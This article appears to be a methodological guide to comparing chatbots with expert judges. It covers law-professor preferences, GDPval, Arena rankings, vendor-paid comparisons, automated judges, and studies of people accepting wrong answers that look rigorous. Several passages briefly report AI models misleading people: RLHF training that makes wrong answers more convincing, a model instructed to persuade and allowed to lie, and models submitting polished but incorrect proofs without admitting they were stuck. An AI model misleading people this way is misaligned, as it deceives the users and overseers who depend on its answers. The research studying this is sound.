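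Prompts should come from the people who will use the chatbot, and the organizer should collect them before seeing any answers. Each law professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, invented situations and policy. The GDPval tasks came from real work and took a professional about seven hours on average. They went through several rounds of review, which made them clearer than many office requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A company whose staff write vague requests should test the chatbots on requests like those.

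The number of prompts matters as well as the number of judgements. The law professors made 2,918 comparisons, but on only 40 questions. If those questions happened to suit the chatbots, another 3,000 comparisons of the same answers would have the same bias. An organizer collecting 400 judgements will usually learn more from 200 prompts with two judges each than from 20 prompts with 20 judges each.

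### Asking the question and hiding the authors

Salinas and colleagues asked the professors which answer they would rather give to a first-year student. The researchers mentioned clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching in the instructions, but told the professors to follow their overall judgement. The professors had to choose one answer, even if they had no clear preference. They could also flag one or both answers as harmful to a student's learning.

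This question suits someone choosing a tutor, but it doesn't measure correctness. A professor could reject a correct answer because a beginner wouldn't understand it, or accept a small mistake in an answer that explains the main idea well. If the organizer also wants to know which chatbot is more accurate, the judges should mark the errors in each answer before saying which they prefer.

To keep the comparison blind, the researchers randomized which answer appeared on the left and tidied all the answers' formatting. They also told the chatbots to write 50 to 108 words, the range that covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers, or up to 155 words for complicated questions. The researchers left in phrases such as "This is a great question!" because many of the professors had written them too.

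Blinding judges is harder when the work is longer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so some judges may have guessed which model they were reading. An organizer can check by asking the judges afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess correctly more often than they would by chance, the comparison was only partly blind.

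### Time, reasons and overlap

When the law study's organizers tried out the task, each comparison took about 45 seconds after some practice, so they asked the professors to judge 150 pairs in about two hours. Reading two 90-word answers takes roughly 45 seconds, so the professors would have had no time to look up a case. They would have had to rely on what they already knew, which may be enough for a subject they teach every year. Seeing all the pairs for one question together would have helped. In GDPval, judges had to open files and check figures, and an expert's first judgment of a particular task took 109 minutes on average.

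Expert judgement is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers from each model to each of 220 tasks and had three experts judge each answer, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. They valued the time for one review at about $86. If every comparison took as long as an expert's first comparison on a task, testing one model would cost about $170,000 in expert time.

Written reasons help to explain a judge's choice. The GDPval judges had to justify their choices, and the researchers used their explanations to classify the models' failures. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Developers can use this information to decide what to fix, and buyers can decide which failure matters more to them. The law professors could also leave comments, but the organizers asked them to do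 so sparingly to save time. Reasons are less reliable evidence than the choice itself, because people may not know what influenced them, but a written reason can show that a judge misunderstood the task.

At least two experts should independently judge some of the same pairs, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a result reflects the answers or one person's taste. The law professors' 2,918 judgements covered 754 different pairs, an average of nearly four per pair. A smaller study could have a second expert judge 100 pairs. If the two experts agree on 75 of them, the margin of error is about eight or nine percentage points, which is small enough to show whether agreement is poor.

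Comparing chatbots with a human baseline, an answer by a person who would otherwise do the work, shows whether the best chatbot is good enough to use. The result depends on how much effort that person made. The law professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, so the study compared chatbots with something like a professor's quick reply in office hours. Professors with more time and the chance to do research might have done better. GDPval used a professional's finished work as its baseline, which is a harder standard.

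### What the law professors preferred

The professors, who could not declare a tie, chose the chatbot's answer over a colleague's in 75.3% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.9% of its comparisons, and NotebookLM, a Google tool which the researchers had given the textbook, won 74.8%. The most successful professor's answers beat the chatbots' in 51% of comparisons, and the least successful professor's did so in 3%. Every professor chose the chatbots' answers more often than their colleagues' answers, and the lowest rate was 56%.

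On average, 3.5% of judges flagged a given chatbot answer as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% for a professor's answer. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the chatbots were about as safe as the better professors and much safer than the worst. Flagging was optional, though, and a mistake that nobody noticed in a quick reading would not count.

The textbook gave NotebookLM no visible advantage. NotebookLM won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42% on questions whose answers were in the textbook. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may not have needed the textbook to answer questions about contract law, or that the textbook's length may have made NotebookLM's answers worse. A company thinking of paying for a chatbot with access to its documents could use the same design to find out whether its staff prefer that chatbot's answers to those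 of one without access.

None of these figures measures correctness. The study assumes that good legal answers often depend on judgement, so two opposing answers can both be strong. That is true of many policy questions, but the professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer. One was whether an offer expires when the other party replies with a counteroffer. The researchers could have written an answer key for such questions and reported accuracy alongside the preferences. Without one, the chatbots' 75% win rate is strong evidence that these professors liked their answers, but weaker evidence that the answers were right.

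### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a common professional standard, beyond a general preference for the chatbots' answers. They looked at pairs of answers by Gemini and a professor that at least two judges had seen, and calculated how often two judges made the same choice. They compared this agreement with a minimum:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2*p*|

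where *p* is the share of judges who chose Gemini's answer in that pair. Agreement was higher than the minimum on most questions. It averaged about 77% on policy, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and on invented situations.

However, agreement can never fall below this minimum. Suppose five professors compare two answers, and three choose Gemini's while two choose the professor's. The minimum is |1 − 1.2|, or 20%. The five judges form ten pairs, of which three agree on Gemini and one agrees on the professor, so the agreement is 40%. This is the lowest agreement possible when five people choose between two answers, yet it is twice the minimum.

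A fairer comparison is with judges who pick at random but each choose Gemini 76% of the time. Two such judges would both choose Gemini in 58% of cases and both choose the professor in 6%, so they would agree about 64% of the time. The professors' agreement was well above that rate on policy questions but barely above it on doctrine and invented situations.

The agreement test doesn't show how much the professors shared an idea of a good answer, but other results in the study suggest that they did to some extent. A judge was more likely to choose a professor's answer over a chatbot's if the other judges had also liked that answer. This was true both of judges whose own answers did well and of those whose answers did badly.

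### Length and legal content

The researchers also examined whether style could explain the chatbots' success. They measured seven features of each answer: length, structure, references to legal sources, words that signal nuance, confident wording, ease of reading, and support for the student, such as questions and guidance. They estimated how differences in these features affected the professors' choices.

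Length was the only feature with a positive and statistically significant effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 65% of comparisons if the other six features were equal. Answers that were easier to read or gave the student more support won less often. The reading score rewards short words and sentences, so it may penalize the precise language that lawyers want. Structure, legal references, nuance and confident wording had no clear effect.

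The effect of length is striking because the answers were so short. As with Arena's votes, though, the extra words may have added something useful, such as an exception to a rule.

The chatbots won more often than the seven features predicted. Salinas and colleagues conclude that better content plausibly explains the difference. That is reasonable, but the features are based on counts of words and sentences, so they miss much of what makes prose seem polished. For example, a professor answering in three minutes may write an awkward sentence that a chatbot would avoid. Having a separate group of experts mark legal errors would provide stronger evidence about content.

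### What GDPval's experts preferred

In GDPval's first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest figure among the seven models tested. Claude did especially well on presentation, such as the layout of slides and documents, and GPT-5 on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1's results varied widely by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), it won 46% of comparisons of PDFs, 45% of spreadsheets and 48% of presentations. On plain text, it won 14%, while GPT-5 won 22%. Text tasks came from different occupations than the other tasks, so visual presentation may not explain the whole difference. Still, Claude's higher overall score is not enough reason for a company to choose it over GPT-5 if it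 wants correct calculations in a plain email.

Better presentation can also raise a model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to check its work, mostly for formatting errors. The instructions eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from corrected content, because GPT-5 also had to check that it had done what the task required.

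Work that loses a comparison can still be acceptable. Other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. They rated about 29% of its work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases, the new experts preferred GPT-5's work. A buyer needs both the win rate and the rate of serious errors, because a chatbot that usually wins may still be too dangerous to use unchecked.

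The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This figure gives full credit when two experts reach the same verdict, and half credit when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Two people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would score 56%. Even people with years of experience and more than an hour per comparison often disagreed. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, since their work was easy to distinguish from a professional's.

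Later human-graded results were much better for the models. A conference poster for *GDPval* reports a score of roughly 74% for the leading model, counting wins and ties. A model exactly as good as the professional would score more than 50% on that measure because it gets full credit for every tie. If 20% of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, therefore also provides the plain win rate. New models don't always receive a score. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article on the model's test scores (EconoTimes, 2026).

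### Using automated judges in place of experts

An automated judge costs far less than an expert, so researchers often check its judgments against a small expert comparison and then use it on many more answers. Patwardhan and colleagues built theirs from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on the same measure. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only one programming language. It also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, a possible sign of bias because language models tend to favour their own answers. The researchers still recommend using human experts.

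Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses an automated judge to rate models on GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1600. These ratings can't be compared with the 74% from human experts, and they don't show how often a professional would prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

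Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge to extend their ranking to newer chatbots. They compared its choices with the professors' majority choice, leaving out one professor at a time. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the professor who agreed with the majority most. It then judged 42,652 new comparisons, in which Claude Opus 4.7 came first and every chatbot ranked above the professors.

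That check is less demanding than it seems. The professors chose chatbots over colleagues about three quarters of the time, so a program that always picked the chatbot would match the majority in most of those pairs without understanding any law. The check also covered only answers by professors, Gemini and NotebookLM, so it provides little evidence of whether Maverick can tell which of two strong newer chatbots the professors would prefer. Salinas and colleagues are more confident in the broad pattern than in the order of closely ranked models.

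The same problem affects *MADE* (2026), in which experts and an automated judge compared reports that three systems had written on language models' abilities in different languages. The judge agreed with the experts on 79.4% of comparisons, and the researchers called it a reliable substitute. But according to the experts, one system won 87.9% of its comparisons. Based on the systems' win rates in the experts' judgments, a program that always ranked the three systems in the same order, without reading the reports, would have agreed with the experts on 78% to 86% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The automated judge also exaggerated the best system's lead, giving it the win in 96.2% of its comparisons.

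Adding a second automated judge may not help, because both judges can make the same errors. In *S$^2$-MAS* (2026), six people and two language models scored 100 profiles of people, created from survey data, on five qualities. The two models gave identical scores in 498 of 500 cases, but on two of the qualities, both scored the profiles between 0.7 and 0.8 points higher on average than people did.

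An organizer should therefore test an automated judge on pairs of answers that experts find close, and check whether it agrees with the experts more often than a simple rule does. If it does, it can help choose which models the experts should evaluate. The report should list its scores in a separate column so that readers don't mistake them for the experts' verdicts.

### Arena's expert prompts

Arena offers a cheaper kind of expert ranking. Arena Expert, introduced in November 2025, uses votes on only "the hardest prompts from expert users", according to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*. The analysis does not explain how Arena identifies these users and mentions no check of their jobs or qualifications. Anyone can vote on Arena, so a difficult medical question could come from a doctor, a student or a well-informed patient. The ranking is therefore best understood as one for difficult questions,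 and a company that needs the views of qualified doctors would have to recruit them.

The choice of prompts makes a large difference. On 1 December 2025, with style control, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points in the overall ranking and Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440. The rating formula predicts from these scores that Grok would win 51% of decided votes overall and that Opus would win 65% on expert prompts.

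Arena attributes the larger gaps between models on expert prompts to experts' higher standards. Difficult questions could produce the same result with ordinary voters, because two models may both answer an easy question well when only one can solve a hard one. Arena could separate the two explanations by asking qualified experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same answers to difficult questions. Arena also chose this pair as an example from 139 models, and Opus 4.5 gained more than any other model on expert prompts, so the contrast may be partly due to chance and somewhat smaller with new votes.

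Arena found that models that reason at length before answering usually did better on expert prompts, with a median gain of 15 points over the general ranking. Other models had a median loss of 9. But the version of Opus 4.5 without this reasoning gained 85 points, more than the version with it. A buyer should therefore compare the exact versions on offer and not assume that the "thinking" version will do better.

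### Comparisons that developers pay for

In June 2026, Microsoft AI introduced its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), said that people preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, but did not give a win rate. According to the company's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model won 49% of these comparisons, tied 6% and lost 45%. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it won 43%, tied 5% and lost 52%, a result the announcement did not mention.

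Surge AI, the data company that criticized Arena's voters for skimming, supplied the judges. They were native English speakers with general or professional backgrounds who had passed tests of fact-checking, reading and following instructions. They were trained raters, but not necessarily experts in the subject of each task. They first checked each answer for problems in five areas, using a search engine to verify facts, and then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. The design is careful, and the separate checks are more informative than the headline result.

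| What judges compared | MAI-Thinking-1 against Sonnet 4.6 | MAI-Thinking-1 against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (−1.5 to 1.5) | +0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Following instructions (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Factual accuracy (−1 to 1) | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Conciseness and relevance (−1 to 1) | +0.11 ± 0.02 | +0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Completeness (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
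| Style and tone (−1 to 1) | +0.08 ± 0.02 | +0.05 ± 0.02 |

Positive numbers favour MAI-Thinking-1. The judges preferred it to Sonnet for its shorter, more relevant answers and better style, but did not find it more accurate. It had the same strengths against Opus, but was slightly worse at following instructions and getting facts right. People may well enjoy using it more than Sonnet, but the comparison is not evidence that it reasons better.

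MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet is small. Counting ties as half wins, its win rate is 52%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points if each task had one judge. That range includes an even result. The range for the average preference in the table just excludes an even result, because that measure also takes into account how strongly the judges felt. Another Microsoft page describes the two models as at "parity", which is a fairer summary than "preferred". The loss to Opus is clearer, since a win rate of 45.5% is well outside the margin of error around 50%.

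Surge has a commercial interest in such results. In its account of the project, it tells developers they can use its evaluations to "prove" how their models compare with the best. This doesn't mean that anyone altered the votes, and Microsoft, to its credit, published its loss to Opus in the technical report. But a developer that pays for several comparisons can announce only the most flattering one, much as it can choose the best of several private versions on Arena.

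A buyer should therefore ask for the wins, ties and losses against every rival the developer tested, and for the settings of each model. The buyer could also ask where the prompts came from. Some of Microsoft's came from conversations with its own Copilot assistant and the rest from experts, so the buyer could ask for separate results for each source, and ask whether Microsoft had trained the model on similar conversations. Microsoft reports "strong" agreement between judges but gives no figure, so the buyer should ask for one, along with the number of judges per task.

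Surge also helps developers train models, so a buyer could also ask whether it supplied any of the preferences used to train the model it was judging. If it did, the model may have learned what Surge's judges like. A developer could help most by providing a sample of the prompts and answers, including some from comparisons its model lost. The buyer's own staff could then judge the answers blind and see whether they agree with Surge's judges.

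## Testing whether judges can tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only looks rigorous

Surge's judges used a search engine to check facts before choosing between MAI-Thinking-1 and its rivals. Most judges have much less help, and one who misses an error may praise a wrong answer for its careful reasoning. Perceived rigour, or how careful, complete and well argued an answer seems to its reader, can therefore differ from measured reasoning quality, which is how the answer scores against an answer key, a proof check or a validated expert rating. To test whether judges can tell the two apart, organizers have to show them some answers known to be wrong.

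### Counting correct and wrong answers separately

The organizer collects a correct and a wrong solution to each of several problems that have an answer key. Real chatbot mistakes are best, because invented ones may be unusually easy or hard to spot. She then prepares two versions of each solution. One states the argument plainly, and the other keeps the same argument and conclusion but adds signs of careful work, such as numbered steps, technical terms, headings and a confident tone. Each judge sees one version of a solution, without the model's name, and either accepts it as correct or rejects it.

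In an invented case, judges assess 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each version.

| | Plain version | Rigorous-looking version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approval (all answers accepted) | 55% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 50 points | 30 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 73% | 60% |

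Discrimination is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. The answers are no better, but approval has risen by 20 points and the judges have become worse at telling which answers to believe. A company that recorded only approval might think its chatbot had improved.

The judges could simply have become more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates leniency from the ability to distinguish. It measures that ability as

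d′ = z(acceptance of correct answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the plain version, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. Judges who kept that ability but relaxed their standard until they accepted 90% of correct answers would accept about 47% of wrong ones. These judges accepted 60%, and their d′ fell to 1.03, so they also became worse at distinguishing the two kinds.

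Judges' overall accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. At the rates in the table, judges would reach the correct verdict on 795 of the answers if they were written plainly and 875 if they looked rigorous. Accuracy would rise because judges would reject fewer correct answers, even though they would accept 30 wrong answers instead of 15.

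Two hundred judgements per version are just enough to detect the 20-point fall in discrimination, which has a margin of error of about 16 points if the judgements are independent. Detecting a smaller change would require many more judgements.

A third version, in which the chatbot explains how it reached its answer, would help. Unlike headings and a confident tone, an explanation gives the judge something to check, so it can reveal a mistake as well as hide one.

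*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when a text was assertive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people working under time limits, without making the model better at the task. Later experiments have tested whether students, the general public and experts are misled in similar ways, and have found some conditions in which they aren't.

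### Students who believed wrong answers

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to compare answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to ten problems in digital logic. Most of the problems involved working out what a circuit will do at each tick of a clock, or how to build one that behaves in a given way. None of the chatbots solved any of the first seven problems, but in 68% of their judgements on those problems, the students judged a wrong answer to be correct.

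The first problem shows how this could happen. The circuit's wiring made it count 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then return to 0. ChatGPT and Claude treated it as an ordinary counter and gave the sequence from 0 to 7, while Gemini stopped at 5. All three gave a familiar textbook explanation. A student would have had to trace the wiring through several clock ticks to find the mistake.

The study is small. Its students chose which chatbots to compare and knew which one had written each answer, so reputation could have influenced them. An automated judge, Perplexity, marked the answers, though it had the official solutions. The marking was also strict. On two of the seven problems, the chatbots' circuits did the required job but broke rules in the question, so a student who accepted them was only partly mistaken. Turing sponsored the research and provided the platform for the comparisons. The paper also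 names the model versions inconsistently.

The students' 68% acceptance rate also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether they could tell wrong answers from correct ones. They had some ability to do so if they would have accepted 95% of correct answers to similar problems, but none if they would have accepted only 68%.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky to reveal who wrote an answer. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings whatever the label. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label but 3.35 when labeled as written by a human. The human label therefore shrank the gap between sound and flawed reasoning from about 1.4 points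 to 0.5. An AI label had little effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a famous chatbot's name would hide errors in the same way. But a label can change the ratings of bad answers alone, and an average over all answers would partly hide that change.

### Explanations and the general public

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger group of 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a chatbot's reply to one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the replies were wrong. The wrong physics reply multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. The wrong medical reply recommended a starting dose five times too high.

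On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct replies at 3.78 and of wrong replies at 3.63. Their trust in correct and wrong replies differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When the researchers revealed the correct answer, this difference grew to almost two standard deviations. People cared whether the chatbot was right, but most could not tell from the reply.

This helps explain why accuracy has only a modest effect on many votes. A voter may want an accurate answer and still choose the wrong one because it seems more accurate.

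Added arguments can make the problem worse even for questions that need only common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers used one correct and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions from two standard tests. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it.

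| Test and information shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, no argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations, argument in favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| General common sense, no argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General common sense, argument in favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot argues at length that something obvious is "plausible", readers may take this as a sign that the matter is less certain than they thought. The gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers shrank by more than 40% in both tests.

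When participants saw an argument for and an argument against each answer, the gaps were 0.97 and 1.46 points, still smaller than with no argument. One weakness of this comparison is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. The questions are also about what is likely in everyday life, so the "correct" answer is the one the test's designers chose rather than a provable fact.

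### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated use teaches people to distrust a bad chatbot. In the test conversations, a model tried to persuade people of an assigned answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. During the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned whether it was right.

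In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students who had only seen it be right, 80% of those who had seen it be right half the time, and 61% of those who had just seen it make four errors in a row.

The 61% figure comes from only 37 students, so its margin of error is about 16 points. The students had also been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers calculated that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance. The model argued for the correct answer in roughly half of these conversations, so not everyone it persuaded ended up wrong. It was also told to be persuasive and allowed to lie, unlike an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake.

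Students nevertheless showed no sign of being able to tell from the quality of the model's arguments when it was right. Across all three groups, the model succeeded in 82% of the fifth conversations in which it argued for a false answer and 76% of those in which it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Learning the correct answers made a large difference. In a second experiment, 128 students had the same kinds of conversations without finding out who was right. The model then persuaded 89% of those it had consistently misled and 90% of those it had consistently helped.

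These two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. After four errors, it persuaded 21% of students who had received feedback and 48% of those who had not. When it only stated the wrong answer, without a conversation, the figures were 6% and 16%. Its arguments therefore persuaded many students who would have ignored the answer alone.

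People who had learned that a model was reliable also trusted it when it was wrong. Among students who received feedback, a model that had been right four times persuaded 67% to abandon a correct answer.

### How much expertise helps

The evidence is mixed on whether experts know enough to resist a bad argument. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. The programmers read short programs and assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result obeys a stated rule. The researchers knew which assertions were correct.

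The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, a difference of 23 points. They felt equally sure of their right and wrong verdicts. The researchers found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions made people more accurate.

One program returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong assertion required [1, 1], with the first list's 1 repeated, so it would have rejected the correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same program recognized it as correct.

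Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English, but explanations did not improve accuracy overall. The programmers were 54% accurate when the explanation omitted part of what the assertion checked and 63% accurate when there was no explanation, though that difference may be due to chance. But they were clearly more confident with the incomplete explanation.

Experience made more difference in a medical experiment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even very experienced radiologists got over half of the misleading cases wrong.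 The system suggested a category without arguing for it, so a chatbot could have a smaller or larger effect.

Training in how to use chatbots does not guarantee that people will catch their errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points over all six cases, so if the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

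References can make a wrong answer more convincing to experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who worked in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

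| What the physicians did | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 34% of 50 decisions | 77% of 121 decisions |
| Abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice | 8% of 25 decisions | 65% of 23 decisions |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

This resembles the pattern in the invented case. Apparent support made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice, but the increase was larger for bad advice. The assistant still helped on average, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It corrected more answers than it spoiled (110 versus 23), mainly because it was usually correct.

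The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported, so harder questions may have produced both misleading passages and more changes of mind. An experiment that attached relevant and irrelevant references to the same answers could separate the effect of the references from that of question difficulty.

In *Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, 11 pathologists rated answers by four early reasoning models to 15 open-ended questions. They preferred the reasoning of Gemini and DeepSeek to that of two OpenAI models, particularly for depth and coherence, although the models were about equally accurate. The preferred models may have reasoned better, since a model can reach a correct diagnosis through a poor argument. They may also have benefited from longer answers that looked more thorough. Accuracy scores alone cannot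 distinguish between these explanations, and 15 questions would reveal only large differences in accuracy.

Mathematicians face a similar problem with proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that experienced mathematicians often notice a proof's "smell" before they check its individual steps. This works fairly well with human authors, because people who lack mathematical intuition tend to leave other signs of trouble. A chatbot can write in a professional style whether or not its argument is valid, so a first impression of its proofs is probably less informative.

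The mathematicians who graded research-level proofs for *IMProofBench* (2025) found that models almost never reported being stuck and often submitted convincing but incorrect proofs. About 10% of the solutions showed a basic misunderstanding of a mathematical concept, though this figure describes 2025 models and is now out of date. The result shows that experts can find serious errors in a polished proof when their task is to grade it. It doesn't show how many errors they missed, because their own grades served as the standard.

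### When people do catch errors

Detailed reasoning does not always mislead judges. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

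Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 points higher than those who worked alone and 7 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% in the group with little or no explanation, so more reasoning did not make them noticeably more likely to follow a mistake. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed mistakes more often, matching its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

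Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the advice was of the same quality in every format, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage. Still, a radiologist can check reasoning steps against the scan much more easily than a confident tone or an impressive reference.

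In another trial, pathologists rarely made harmful errors by adopting an AI system's wrong predictions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and that only 12 observations met the researchers' definition of this kind of harm. The result may not apply to chatbots, because the system interprets images and does not write persuasive explanations, and because the pathologists could examine the evidence themselves.

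The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could also detect false arguments on some questions. Their first conversation was always about a question they had answered confidently. In the first two experiments combined, when the model disagreed with them in that conversation, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. People seem to recognize bad arguments better when they already know something about the subject, though confidence is an imperfect sign of knowledge, since the students were often confident in wrong answers.

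The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. People succeeded in 65% of attempts to persuade someone of a true answer and 33% of attempts with a false one. GPT-5 succeeded in 78% and 63%, respectively. The gap between true and false answers was 32 points for people and 15 for GPT-5, although chance could account for the difference between those gaps. If the difference is real, one reason could be that a model can construct a fluent case for something false more easily than a person can.

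### Helping judges find the fault

An answer key is the most reliable remedy where one exists. The organizer can use it to mark correctness herself, then ask judges which correct answer is clearest or most useful. She can also show judges the correct answer after each early verdict, as Jones and colleagues did. In their first two experiments, students who received this feedback followed the consistently wrong model less often than students who didn't (61% versus 89%), but followed the consistently right model about as often. Judges should then assess new problems, so that they have to find the errors themselves.

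Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. More time might not have helped the second group, since people who suspect an error naturally spend longer looking for it. But the law professors' comparison allowed 45 seconds per pair, which leaves little time to check a chain of reasoning.

Judges can use extra time better if they know what to look for. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they assessed five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through a counterexample. In most of those cases, they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they reached the wrong verdict 7 times out of 12.

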